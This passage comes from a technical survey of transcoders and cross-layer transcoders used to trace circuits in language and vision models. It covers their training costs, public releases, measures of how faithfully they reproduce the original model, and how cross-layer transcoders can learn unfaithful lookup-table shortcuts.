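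Ordinary data-parallel training puts a full copy of the CLT on each GPU, so adding GPUs doesn't reduce the memory each one needs. Feature sharding splits the features across GPUs. All the GPUs process the same tokens, each computes its own features' part of the reconstruction, and they add up the parts. For a CLT on Gemma 2 2B, the sum has 26 × 2,304 (about 60,000) numbers per token. Ameisen and colleagues calculated that a GPU does the same amount of arithmetic for a CLT as for per-layer transcoders but exchanges $L$ times as much data, so the network can become the bottleneck.

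EleutherAI's library splits the decoder across GPUs by output dimension. The GPUs exchange only the positions and values of the active features, about 200 numbers per token if 100 features are active. In a test on four GPUs, this reached 47.8% of the theoretical speed, compared with 40% for feature sharding.

### Storing the activations

Training a CLT requires the input and output of every MLP in the model. For Llama 3.2 1B, that is 16 layers × 2 vectors × 2,048 numbers × 2 bytes, or 131 kB per token. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that storing these activations for a billion tokens takes more than 130 TB.

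Saving activations to disk takes time at first but is worthwhile if a group reuses them in several runs. *CLT-Forge* compresses them by rounding each number to one of 256 levels, with a separate scale for each layer, then applying ordinary file compression. Its developers report that this reduced the activations for a 300-million-token run from about 20 TB to around 4 TB, although the arithmetic above gives 39 TB before compression. The rounding also introduces a 12.5% reconstruction error, so the CLT trains on somewhat distorted activations.

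EleutherAI's library avoids storing activations by computing them during training, one layer at a time, but it can't shuffle the tokens. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results. Lindsey and colleagues found that it made training less stable but had little effect on the final model, and suggested that large batches may make shuffling less important.

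They also recommend training a transcoder with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the extra ones. For a given final size, this gave better graphs than sparse training without pruning. JumpReLU worked best for their CLTs, but TopK was easier to tune because the researcher sets the number of active features directly.

### The main public releases

Google published the first transcoders for Gemma 2 2B in 2024 as *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders*. Its second collection, announced on 19 December 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), covers the whole Gemma 3 family (Google, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*). Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski trained several sets while building *circuit-tracer*, and the company BluelightAI has published CLTs for two small Qwen3 models. A dash in the table marks details missing from the release's listing or model card.

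| Release | Date | Model | Kind | Features per layer | Activation function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunefsky and colleagues | 2024 | GPT2-small | Per-layer | 24,576 | ReLU |
| Gemma Scope | 2024 | Gemma 2 2B | Per-layer | 16k | JumpReLU |
| EleutherAI | 2025 | Llama 3.2 1B | Skip | 131,072 | TopK |
| Hanna and Piotrowski | 2025 | Gemma 2 2B | CLT | 16k or 98k | ReLU |
| Hanna and Piotrowski | 2025 | Llama 3.2 1B | CLT | 33k | ReLU |
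| Hanna and Piotrowski | 2025 | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer | 163,840 | ReLU |
| BluelightAI | Updated December 2025 and March 2026 | Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B | CLT | 20k | – |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Per-layer, with or without skip | 16k to 262k for full sets | – |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3 270M and 1B | CLT | – | – |
| Llama Scope 2 (OpenMOSS) | By April 2026 | Qwen3-1.7B | Transcoders and Lorsa | 16k Lorsa heads | 64 active heads per token |
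| *circuit-tracer* list | – | GPT-OSS-20B | CLT | 131k in the set's name | – |

Neuronpedia lists Llama Scope 2, despite its name, as a set for a Qwen model. The smaller of the two Gemma 2 2B CLTs has the same dimensions as the worked example, and the larger has about 85 billion weights.

*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls skip connections "strictly beneficial" and recommends the skip transcoders for attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues found that skip connections reduced reconstruction error in GPT-2 but did not generally improve its attribution graphs, though they gave some advantage in Llama.

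### Running a large replacement on a small machine

Circuit tracing with these sets requires far less hardware than training them. *circuit-tracer* loads decoder vectors from disk only when it needs them, so it uses about as much memory as the original model. Its developers recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. Neuronpedia runs the same software in a browser, and its users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time Lindsey and colleagues wrote.

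In one of the developers' examples, Gemma 2 2B completes "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in" with "Austin", and the graph contains features for Texas between Dallas and the answer. Hanna and Piotrowski tested these features by multiplying the features' activations by −4 and setting features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, to 10 times their original values. The most likely answer changed from "Austin", at 44%, to "Sacramento", at 30%. This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, though such large changes to the activations don't show how much it relies on that step in ordinary use.

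### What scale has made possible

Replacements for larger models let researchers study behaviour that small models don't have. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen asked Qwen3 models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", a model has to anticipate "accountant". Only the 14B model did this consistently. Its graphs contained features for "accountant" that promoted "an". Removing such features made "an" less likely where the models had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where they had been wrong.

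All five sets of Qwen3 transcoders have 163,840 features per layer, while the width of the residual stream grows from 1,024 dimensions in the smallest model to 5,120 in the largest. The number of features per dimension therefore falls from 160 to 32. Adding features has a drawback, though, because large cross-layer transcoders tend to split concepts too finely.

Cross-layer features remain rare for larger models. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a width of 5,376. With 262,144 features per layer, its per-layer transcoders have about 175 billion weights, and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) would have about 2.8 trillion. Even with 16,384 features per layer, a CLT would need 177 billion.

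Coverage of mixture-of-experts models is also limited. Each MLP layer in these models consists of several smaller networks, and a router sends each token to a few of them, so a transcoder for the whole layer has to imitate both the router's choices and the networks' outputs. The only such model on *circuit-tracer*'s list is GPT-OSS-20B. The list omits GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3's mixture-of-experts models, and its Qwen3 transcoders cover only dense models smaller than 32B.

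Outside researchers can't train a replacement model for a closed commercial model because they don't have access to its internal activations. Anthropic has published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only its own staff can build new ones.

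## How closely replacement models reproduce the original (2025–2026)

Before relying on a circuit traced with a public replacement model, a researcher needs to know how closely the replacement behaves like the original. Research groups measure this in five main ways, listed roughly from least to most demanding.

| Measure | What researchers compare | Reconstruction errors added back? | What it can miss |
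|---|---|---|---|
| FVU of one layer | The outputs of the MLP and its replacement | No | Small errors that later layers depend on, and errors that build up across layers |
| KL divergence with all layers replaced | The two models' next-token probabilities | No | Internal differences that don't affect the output |
| Top-token agreement | The two models' most likely next tokens | No | Changes in all the other probabilities |
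| Replacement and completeness scores | The influence of features and of error nodes in a graph | Yes | Connections that the original model doesn't have |
| Agreement under perturbation | The effects of the same change in both models | Yes, in Anthropic's main test | Kinds of change that nobody tried |

These measures don't always agree. For instance, replacements made from a layer's own neurons do better on KL than you would expect from their FVU. Top-token agreement can also differ from KL. If the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.22 and the replacement gives 0.38, 0.40 and 0.22, the KL divergence is only 0.001, but the top tokens differ. If the original gives 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 and the replacement gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the top token is the same, but the KL divergence is 0.49.

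### Matching the next token

Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in their 18-layer model, without adding back errors or freezing attention patterns, and measured how often the replacement model's top token matched the original's. They used random passages from the Pile, a public text collection, excluding its books, and kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. With the largest CLT, which has 10 million features, the top tokens matched in 50% of cases.

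This filter removes easy tokens, on which the two models would probably agree more often. It also removes tokens that the original model got wrong. On those tokens, several candidates often have similar probabilities, so a small error can change which one ranks first. Agreement on unfiltered text could therefore be higher or lower than 50%.

Replacement models agreed with the original more often as the number of features increased, and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) matched it more often than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. The result for the MLPs' own neurons depends on the threshold below which they are set to zero, because a low threshold barely changes the model but leaves many neurons active. Both kinds of transcoder achieved substantially better trade-offs between reconstruction error, sparsity and interpretability than the neurons did.

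*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. It studies how Qwen3 models perform three tasks in a memory system for AI agents: extracting facts from a conversation, deciding what to do with each fact, and answering questions from the stored facts. With per-layer transcoders, the replacement for the 0.6B model had the same top token as the original on 148 of 150 prompts (98.7%), with 50 prompts per task. The 14B replacement also matched on 148, and the 4B and 8B replacements matched on 146 (97.3%).

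| | 50% figure | 98.7% figure |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Anthropic's 18-layer research model | Qwen3 0.6B |
| Replacement | CLT, 10 million features in total | Per-layer transcoders, 4.6 million features in total |
| Text | Random passages from the Pile | Prompts for three memory tasks |
| Position tested | Tokens the model predicts correctly but without high confidence | The first word of an answer in a fixed format |
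| Errors added back | No | Not specified |

The two percentages can't be compared, mainly because the prompts differ too much in difficulty. Mao's group ended each prompt with the start of a fixed-format record, which leaves few plausible next tokens. When the model decides what to do with a fact, the next word is "ADD", "UPDATE", "DELETE" or "NONE". In the extraction task, the record already contains "User", so a verb usually follows.

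Agreement also depends on whether the group added the reconstruction errors back, as it did when tracing circuits. If it did, agreement would be nearly perfect however poor the transcoders were. Either easy prompts or added errors could explain why the average KL divergence for the 0.6B model was only 0.0004.

Mao and colleagues found no circuits for extracting facts in the 0.6B model and argue that the 98.7% rules out poor transcoders as the reason. This argument is weak, because a replacement model can get the first word right without having the features a researcher would need to find such a circuit.

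### How errors build up

When all the replacements run together, errors from earlier ones distort the inputs to later ones. Each replacement then receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, so its error may be larger than its FVU suggests.

An error in one transcoder can grow in the next layer, even if the next transcoder is perfectly accurate on the original model's activations. Suppose an MLP adds 1.2 along some direction, but its transcoder adds only 0.9. A feature in the next layer reads this direction, has a JumpReLU threshold of 1 and writes its activation back along the same direction. In the original model's stream, the feature activates at 1.2 and raises the total to 2.4. In the replacement model, 0.9 is below the threshold, so the feature stays off and the total remains 0.9. The gap grows from 0.3 to 1.5.

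In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text labels. Its image network is a 12-layer transformer whose tokens are patches of the image, plus a class token that comes to represent the whole image. The group trained per-layer transcoders and CLTs with 128 active features per token, then replaced the MLPs in longer and longer ranges of layers. The table shows accuracy on images from 100 categories, where the original model scores 80.42%.

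| Layers replaced (counting from 0) | Tokens affected | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 11 | All | 80.74% | 80.58% |
| 7 to 11 | All | 80.02% | 80.44% |
| 3 to 11 | All | 76.54% | 75.36% |
| 0 to 11 | All | 70.10% | 68.90% |
| 0 to 11 | Class token only | 80.46% | 80.86% |

CLTs did about as well as per-layer transcoders here, unlike in Anthropic's language model. Replacing the MLPs for the class token alone did not reduce performance, since the patch tokens still passed through the original MLPs. Replacing them for all tokens in every layer reduced performance by about 10 to 12 percentage points.

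The drop seems to come from errors that accumulate across layers, with early errors passing through more of them, rather than from poor replacements for the early layers, which only the longer ranges include. The group plotted the errors for individual layers on another set of images. The CLTs reconstructed the first and last layers almost perfectly and were least accurate around layers 7 to 9. Replacing layers 7–11 still did no harm on those images, while extending the range from layers 3–11 to all 12 layers lowered the CLT's accuracy from 54.8% to 51.1%.

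Small differences in FVU can lead to large differences in the whole model's score. A version of CLIP with smaller patches scored 84.34% before replacement. Replacing every MLP with a CLT lowered the score by 1.2 points when the CLT's average FVU was about 0.05, and by 13.6 points when it was 0.09.

Accuracy can also hide changes in the model's behavior. When the group replaced only the class token's MLPs, the CLT was slightly more accurate than the original, so it must have classified some images differently. These differences make it a less exact reproduction, even though they improved accuracy.

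### Graph scores on open models

Once researchers add the errors back, the replacement and completeness scores show how much of the attribution graph depends on error nodes. To calculate them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every connection and divide it by the total for the node that receives it. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

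$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Using absolute values can make errors look less important than they are. Suppose a feature receives +10 and −9 from other features and +1 from an error node. Its total input is 2, half of which comes from the error. But the absolute values add up to 20, so the error counts for only 5%.

Researchers usually read pruned attribution graphs, which explain less than the full ones. On one acronym prompt, Anthropic's default pruning produced a graph with 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while lighter pruning produced one with 236 nodes and a score of 0.87.

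In a 2025 multi-laboratory study, Lindsey and colleagues compared per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with roughly equal numbers of parameters on GPT-2, using 131,072 features per layer for the per-layer transcoders and 32,768 for the CLTs. They trained each on 100 million tokens and scored graphs for 260 prompts. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores at the same sparsity, although per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B. This supports Anthropic's result on other models, and matching the number of parameters makes the comparison fairer than matching the number of features.

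Skip connections lowered the reconstruction error on GPT-2 but did not generally improve the graphs, partly because the skip connection's linear map affects reconstruction error and the replacement score differently. Suppose the residual stream entering a layer contains 8 units from earlier features and 2 from earlier errors, and the map passes on half of each. All 5 units passed on help reduce the reconstruction error, but 1 of them still comes from an error node in the graph, which counts against the replacement score. The group thinks that skip connections may carry earlier errors forward and amplify their effect.

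The group continued training a set of skip transcoders for GPT-2 to reduce the KL divergence of the whole replacement model as well as the reconstruction error, but this did not help either.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, all layers replaced | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Average FVU | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The outputs moved closer to GPT-2's, but the graphs became slightly worse, so a better match on outputs doesn't guarantee a more complete graph. The drop comes from one way of combining the two losses, and the group notes that more weight on reconstruction might have given a different result.

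### Changing both models

A graph with few errors could still wrongly predict how the original model responds to a change, so Ameisen and colleagues compared their graphs' predictions with the effects of changing features in that model.

Changing a cross-layer feature one layer at a time can count part of its effect twice. For example, a feature may write to layers 2 and 3, while part of layer 3's output in the original model is a response to layer 2. Removing the feature's contribution at layer 2 then already changes layer 3's output, and removing its contribution at layer 3 as well would repeat some of that change. To avoid this, the group calculated the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, held them fixed, and let only later layers respond. It also kept the attention patterns fixed.

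On 20 prompts, the group removed each feature in turn and measured the change in the output. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted this change better than its direct connection to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did.

The group also measured how removing one feature affected later ones. The influence in the graph and the measured effect had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.72, so the graphs rank effects by strength fairly well. But both quantities ignore sign, so the test doesn't show whether a feature that promotes another in the graph actually suppresses it.

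Some agreement in such experiments is automatic. Suppose that in the graph, feature A activates B, which activates C. With frozen attention, the direct effect of A on B follows from fixed weights, so suppressing A is almost certain to lower B. Only the later effects on C and on the output test the graph.

In a broader test, the group changed one token's residual stream in both the original model and the local replacement model by adding a random vector, adding the direction a feature reads, or changing an earlier feature. It then compared how the activations shifted in each later layer.

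One layer later, the shifts in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a relative squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so these figures are consistent with shifts of about equal size that point roughly 37 degrees apart.

The agreement fell further with every layer. The directions diverged gradually, but the sizes could become extremely inaccurate, and larger CLTs did worse on both. The group suspects that the frozen normalization causes the errors in size, because in the original model a change that lengthens the residual stream vector also increases the normalization divisor, which dampens the effect.

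Per-layer transcoders gave similar results for direction. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest sets it grew slightly faster over the following layers. Ameisen's group thinks the shorter paths through a CLT may explain this.

These results suggest that a graph is more reliable about effects a few layers away than about long chains. Changing features usually had the expected effect in the group's case studies, which seems at odds with these results, but the case studies require much less precision and the changes are often large. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", one feature promotes words with "A" as their second letter. Reversing the sign of its activation had only a minor effect on the answer, and the group had to multiply the activation by −5 to see a clear effect. They think such large changes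 are necessary partly because the features capture the model's mechanisms incompletely.

### An image generator

Running only a few transcoders at a time can limit the build-up of errors. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, did this with FLUX.1, a transformer that generates images by removing noise in several steps. Text and image tokens pass through its first 19 blocks in separate streams, each with its own MLPs. For the case studies, the group used 32 transcoders, one per stream in 16 of these blocks, and left the later blocks unchanged.

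The MLPs' inputs shift from one denoising step to the next, so a transcoder that works well at one step may not work at another. Each transcoder therefore also takes the current step as an input. Without this input, the text-stream transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

The group built a local replacement model of the generator to trace a feature. It tested a graph by changing the features during image generation and running only the MLPs containing those features through their transcoders. Errors in the other transcoders therefore can't affect the image, but this also means the tests don't show how FLUX.1 would behave with all 32 MLPs replaced and no errors added back.

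In one set of tests, the group tried to overcome the generator's tendency to give an object its usual colour. Annotators judged the images without knowing which change had produced them. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing only the feature that the graph explained, and destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features chosen because they fire together. This is evidence that the graphs identify useful features to change, though the group found its case studies through an exploratory search and kept the graphs that suggested a testable hypothesis.

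## Replacements that compute by a different route (2025–2026)

The perturbation tests of Ameisen and colleagues showed that a replacement model can match the original exactly on a prompt and still respond differently when perturbed. Researchers can use small networks whose workings are known in advance to see how such mismatches arise.

A replacement is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its outputs by the same computation as the original. Olah expects this to be a matter of degree and distinguishes it from simplicity. A transcoder that approximates one multidimensional feature with many small ones gives an account that is harder to read but may still be correct, while one that uses the wrong mechanism leads researchers to false conclusions.

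Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee faithfulness, even when training could have found an exact copy of the layer. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder on a sparse layer, giving it the same width and sparsity as the layer. Its normalized error was only 0.01, yet the average similarity between neurons and their closest features corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Neurons that rarely fire contribute little to the error, so they may account for part of the mismatch.

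The same group also trained an ordinary dense MLP to imitate that sparse layer. With 1,024 neurons instead of 8,192, it reached a normalized error of 0.078, so it computed nearly the same function, but with very different units. A typical dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. One dense neuron combined sparse-layer neurons that promote body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time.

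### A feature for one memorized input

In Olah's toy model, the layer to imitate returns the absolute value of each input, which takes two ReLU neurons per input:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained with a tanh sparsity penalty finds these two features for each input without difficulty. (With an L1 penalty, it learned duplicates and was generally messier.)

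Olah then made one data point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear repeatedly in the training data. At a repetition rate of 5%, the transcoder learned an additional feature of the form

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(s\, p \cdot x - b)$$

where $s$ and $b$ are constants. This feature fires on $p$ and writes $p$. The layer has no such mechanism, since it treats every input separately. The ordinary features for the first three inputs also changed the directions they read, so that they no longer fired on $p$.

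A simplified version with three inputs and no negative values shows why this helps. The absolute value of each input then equals the input, so three features that each read one input compute it exactly. Suppose the memorizing transcoder has a feature that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes $(1, 1, 1)$, and ordinary features that read $(1, -0.6, -0.6)$, $(-0.6, 1, -0.6)$ and $(-0.6, -0.6, 1)$.

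| Input | Correct output | Active features, faithful | Active features, memorizing | Output, memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 1)$ | $(1, 1, 1)$ | 3 | 1 | $(1, 1, 1)$ |
| $(0.8, 0, 0)$ | $(0.8, 0, 0)$ | 1 | 1 | $(0.8, 0, 0)$ |
| $(1, 1, 0)$ | $(1, 1, 0)$ | 2 | 2 | $(0.4, 0.4, 0)$ |

The memorizing transcoder uses two fewer active features whenever $p$ appears, an average of 0.1 fewer per example if $p$ makes up 5% of the data. However, it makes errors on inputs such as $(1, 1, 0)$, which are rare when most inputs are zero.

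Memorization therefore requires both a repeated data point and a sparsity penalty. The penalty favors using one feature instead of three, but the saving matters only if the data point is repeated often enough. Olah varied the repetition and the penalty and found that their product determined whether the memorizing feature appeared. He measured memorization by how much more a feature writes along $p$ than along any single input. The feature that writes $(1, 1, 1)$ with activation 1 scores $\sqrt{3} - 1 \approx 0.73$, while one that writes $(1, 0, 0)$ scores zero.

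Text collections contain many repeated passages, such as licences and standard legal notices. Olah points out that language models probably memorize some of these. If so, a faithful transcoder should have features for them. But a feature that fires on a single passage could also mean that only the transcoder memorized it, and the feature's activations don't show which is true.

### Matching the Jacobian

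The two transcoders in the example give the same output on $p$, but they respond differently to small changes around it. Their Jacobians at $p$ are

$$J_{\text{faithful}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{memorizing}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the first input falls from 1 to 0.9, the layer's output changes to $(0.9, 1, 1)$, while the memorizing transcoder's changes to $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$. Olah therefore proposed adding a penalty to the training loss for the difference between the two Jacobians:

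$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between all their entries, which is 6 in the example.

He gives a more general reason for using the Jacobian. Many sets of weights compute the same function, which is a problem for the natural approach of comparing mechanisms by their weights. For example, the function stays the same if one reorders the neurons, or doubles a ReLU neuron's input weights and halves its output weights. Neither operation changes the Jacobian. Researchers can also see which neurons are active together by looking at how the Jacobian varies across inputs.

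Computing full Jacobians during training would be extremely expensive. For a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, each one has about 16.8 million entries per token. Olah's cheaper estimate multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector $v$ and compares the results:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\; K\, \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v \rVert^2$$

The constant $K$ depends on how long the random vectors are. If each entry of $v$ is randomly 1 or −1, $K$ is 1. In the example, $v = (1, -1, 1)$ gives $(1, -1, 1)$ for the layer and $(1, 1, 1)$ for the transcoder, a squared difference of 4. Six of the eight possible vectors give 4 and the other two give 12, so the average is 6, as it should be. Training can use one or a few random vectors per token, because the estimate is right on average.

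With this penalty, the memorizing feature disappeared. The features for the first three inputs remained slightly rotated, so the result was close to the true mechanism but not identical.

A transcoder can also satisfy the penalty without becoming more faithful. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias can have a steep slope even when it is barely active. For example, $\text{ReLU}(100\,x_1 - 99.99)$ is only 0.01 at $x_1 = 1$, but its slope there is 100. An L1 penalty on this feature would be small, whereas a penalty on the number of active features would count it in full. The tanh penalty is closer to such a count and helped significantly in Olah's tests. He also suggests penalizing the size of each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the length of its reading direction times the length of its writing direction.

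Matching the original layer's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable, because superposition affects that Jacobian. Suppose one feature is active, and the layer computes it with ten neurons that also help to represent other things. The Jacobian then has one large component for the feature and about nine small ones for the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that reproduced all ten would also reproduce side effects of how the layer stores its features. Olah therefore wants a better match but not an exact one. In a real model, nobody knows which small components are side effects, so it is hard to know how close the match should be. The note is preliminary and demonstrates the penalty only on the toy layer.

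### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

Olah argues that there is a limit to how far a single-layer transcoder can diverge from the original model, because it has to predict the true output after one step of computation. Two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every step would probably be the same program. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also has to match every MLP's output, but its first-layer features can write directly to the later outputs, skipping the steps in between.

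*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper by Georg Lange and colleagues, shows what can go wrong. They built a network by hand that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The network has two MLP layers, no attention, and a residual stream with a separate dimension for each of its nine values. The first layer has four neurons:

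$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

The second layer has one neuron:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

| $a, b, c, d$ | $e, f, g, h$ | $i$ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, -1, 1, -1$ | $1, 0, 1, 0$ | 1 | Both XORs are true |
| $1, -1, 1, 1$ | $1, 0, 0, 0$ | 0 | Only the first is true |
| $1, 1, 1, 1$ | $0, 0, 0, 0$ | 0 | Neither is true |

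In the top row, $a$ and $b$ differ, so $e$ is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. Likewise, $g$ is 1. The second layer adds them and subtracts 1, which leaves 1. If only one of the XORs is true, the result is 0. The second layer uses the first layer's results, not the original inputs.

The group trained per-layer transcoders and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer in the CLT. Both reconstructed the network perfectly. The second per-layer transcoder read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and fired only when the answer was true, like the real neuron.

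The CLT, by contrast, used eight first-layer features as a lookup table and never activated a feature in the second layer. Four of the features each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values. When the answer was true, only one feature was active in the whole CLT.

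For the top row of the table, such a feature could compute $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$, which is 1 on that input and 0 on the other 15. It would write 1 to $e$ and $g$ at the first layer and 1 to $i$ at the second. An attribution graph would then show the inputs causing the final answer directly, with $e$ and $g$ as by-products. Since the CLT makes no reconstruction errors, the graph would have no error nodes, and its replacement and completeness scores would be perfect.

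Setting $e$ to zero after the first layer changes $i$ from 1 to 0 in the network, but $i$ stays at 1 in the CLT because it doesn't depend on $e$ there.

### Why the loss favours the shortcut

The shortcut incurs a smaller penalty because the CLT loss penalizes the joint length of a feature's decoder vectors, so an active feature can write to more layers with little added penalty. If a feature already writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, writing to a tenth raises its joint length only from 3 to 3.16, whereas a separate feature for that layer would add 1. With a TopK limit on active features instead of a penalty, the extra vector doesn't count toward the limit.

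In the toy network, the feature that writes $e$, $g$ and $i$ has a joint length of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. A CLT that follows the network's two steps needs at least two features active on the same input, one that writes $e$ and $g$ (length $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$) and one in the second layer that writes $i$ (length 1). The table compares the sparsity penalties for activations of 1 and a tanh constant of 1.

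| How the penalty treats decoder vectors | Shortcut, one feature | Two steps, two features |
|---|---|---|
| Joint length | 1.73 | 2.41 |
| Sum of the lengths per layer | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| tanh of the joint length | 0.94 | 1.65 |
| tanh of the sum | 0.98 | 1.65 |
| Count of active features | 1 | 2 |

Lange's group thought summing the lengths was the most promising remedy but had not yet tried it. The table suggests that summing works only without tanh, where it removes the shortcut's advantage but doesn't give the two-step version a lower penalty. With tanh, which levels off at 1, summing has little effect. To penalize each layer, the loss would have to apply tanh to each layer's length separately, which gives both versions a penalty of 1.65.

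Jakob Hansen, who trained the Qwen3 CLTs that BluelightAI published, had tried summed lengths together with tanh. He saw little difference in how active features were spread over the layers. Decoder lengths also varied more, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh, so he suggested a separate penalty on decoder lengths. His report was informal and gave no figures, but it is consistent with the arithmetic above.

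The shortcut is limited because a lookup table usually needs more features than a step-by-step computation. Two XORs have four true combinations to recognise, but ten would have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. A two-step description of ten XORs would need 20 intermediate features and one for the answer. The loss doesn't penalise inactive features, so the only limit on the table is the size of the CLT. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such tables may be infeasible for the much larger variety of inputs a language model receives, which could force a CLT to learn the intermediate steps.

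Other possible remedies, also untested, include the following:

- Penalize large differences in the number of active features between layers. This could force a CLT to invent features for layers that really do little.
- Let each feature write to only a few layers. With a limit of five, a CLT for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would need 120 sets of decoder vectors instead of 351, so it would also be cheaper to train. Shortcuts within those five layers would still be possible.
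- Reward features whose activations correlate with those of the layer's own neurons.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

If CLTs move computation into early layers, they should have more active features there than per-layer transcoders do. Lange's group trained both kinds on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens, about 10,000 features per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active features per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers. The per-layer transcoders, which the group also trained jointly on the summed loss, had similar numbers of active features in all layers.

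They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using Hanna and Piotrowski's CLT and Google's per-layer transcoders. The prompts were memorized passages, sentences written for the test and random text from the internet. (The group reports 60 prompts in one place and 45 in another.) For each graph, they calculated the share of positive contributions to the most likely next token that came from features up to a given layer. This share grew roughly in proportion to depth with per-layer transcoders, but with the CLT nearly all the positive contributions came from features in the first two layers.

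Both results fit the theory, but a CLT that worked as intended could produce them too. A CLT is meant to merge the copies of a persistent feature into one early feature, which also moves activity and influence to early layers. The Gemma comparison has another weakness: the two sets of transcoders come from different developers and use different activation functions.

In its greater-than study, Goodfire also found features that look like entries in a lookup table. One of them affected the prediction only when the starting year was 1711, and promoted numbers around 11. However, Goodfire chose the features from a graph for 1711 and measured each one in isolation. On ordinary text, this feature fired before numbers under 30 in many contexts, so it may be less narrow than it seemed.

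The most detailed case is the MIT License, a common software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". The per-layer transcoder graph had two important groups of late features. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other fires in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Together they make "sell" almost certain. On this account, the model applies general knowledge of grammar and adds a small memorized correction.

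Lange and colleagues found no counterpart in the CLT to the verb-list features. The CLT's graph also had a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and another that fires on the commas of this particular list. Both got most of their input from features in the first two layers that identify single tokens or fire on everything. This graph suggests that the model simply recalls the licence.

The verb-list features fired at the expected place in 11 of 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Multiplying their activations by −0.7 changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". In a licence the group invented, the same scaling moved the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing".

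These tests make it unlikely that the verb-list features are an artifact of the per-layer transcoders, because the features respond to a general pattern and changing them affects Gemma's output. The tests don't show how much the model relies on these features when it continues the real licence. Gemma's true circuit for this text is unknown, and the group concedes that the CLT's account could be correct.

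### Telling a shared feature from a skipped step

A CLT feature that writes to several layers is faithful if those layers compute the feature jointly, but not if a later layer computes something new from what an earlier one wrote. The CLT's weights can look the same either way. Lange's group proposes two ways to distinguish the two cases in the original model.

One is to compare directions. If the earlier layer writes in a direction nearly at right angles to the later layer's, the group takes this as clear evidence of a separate step. In the toy network, $e$ and $i$ are at right angles. But the crosscoder experiments of Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLP layers often rewrite an existing feature in a different direction without changing its meaning much, so a large angle may be less conclusive in a language model.

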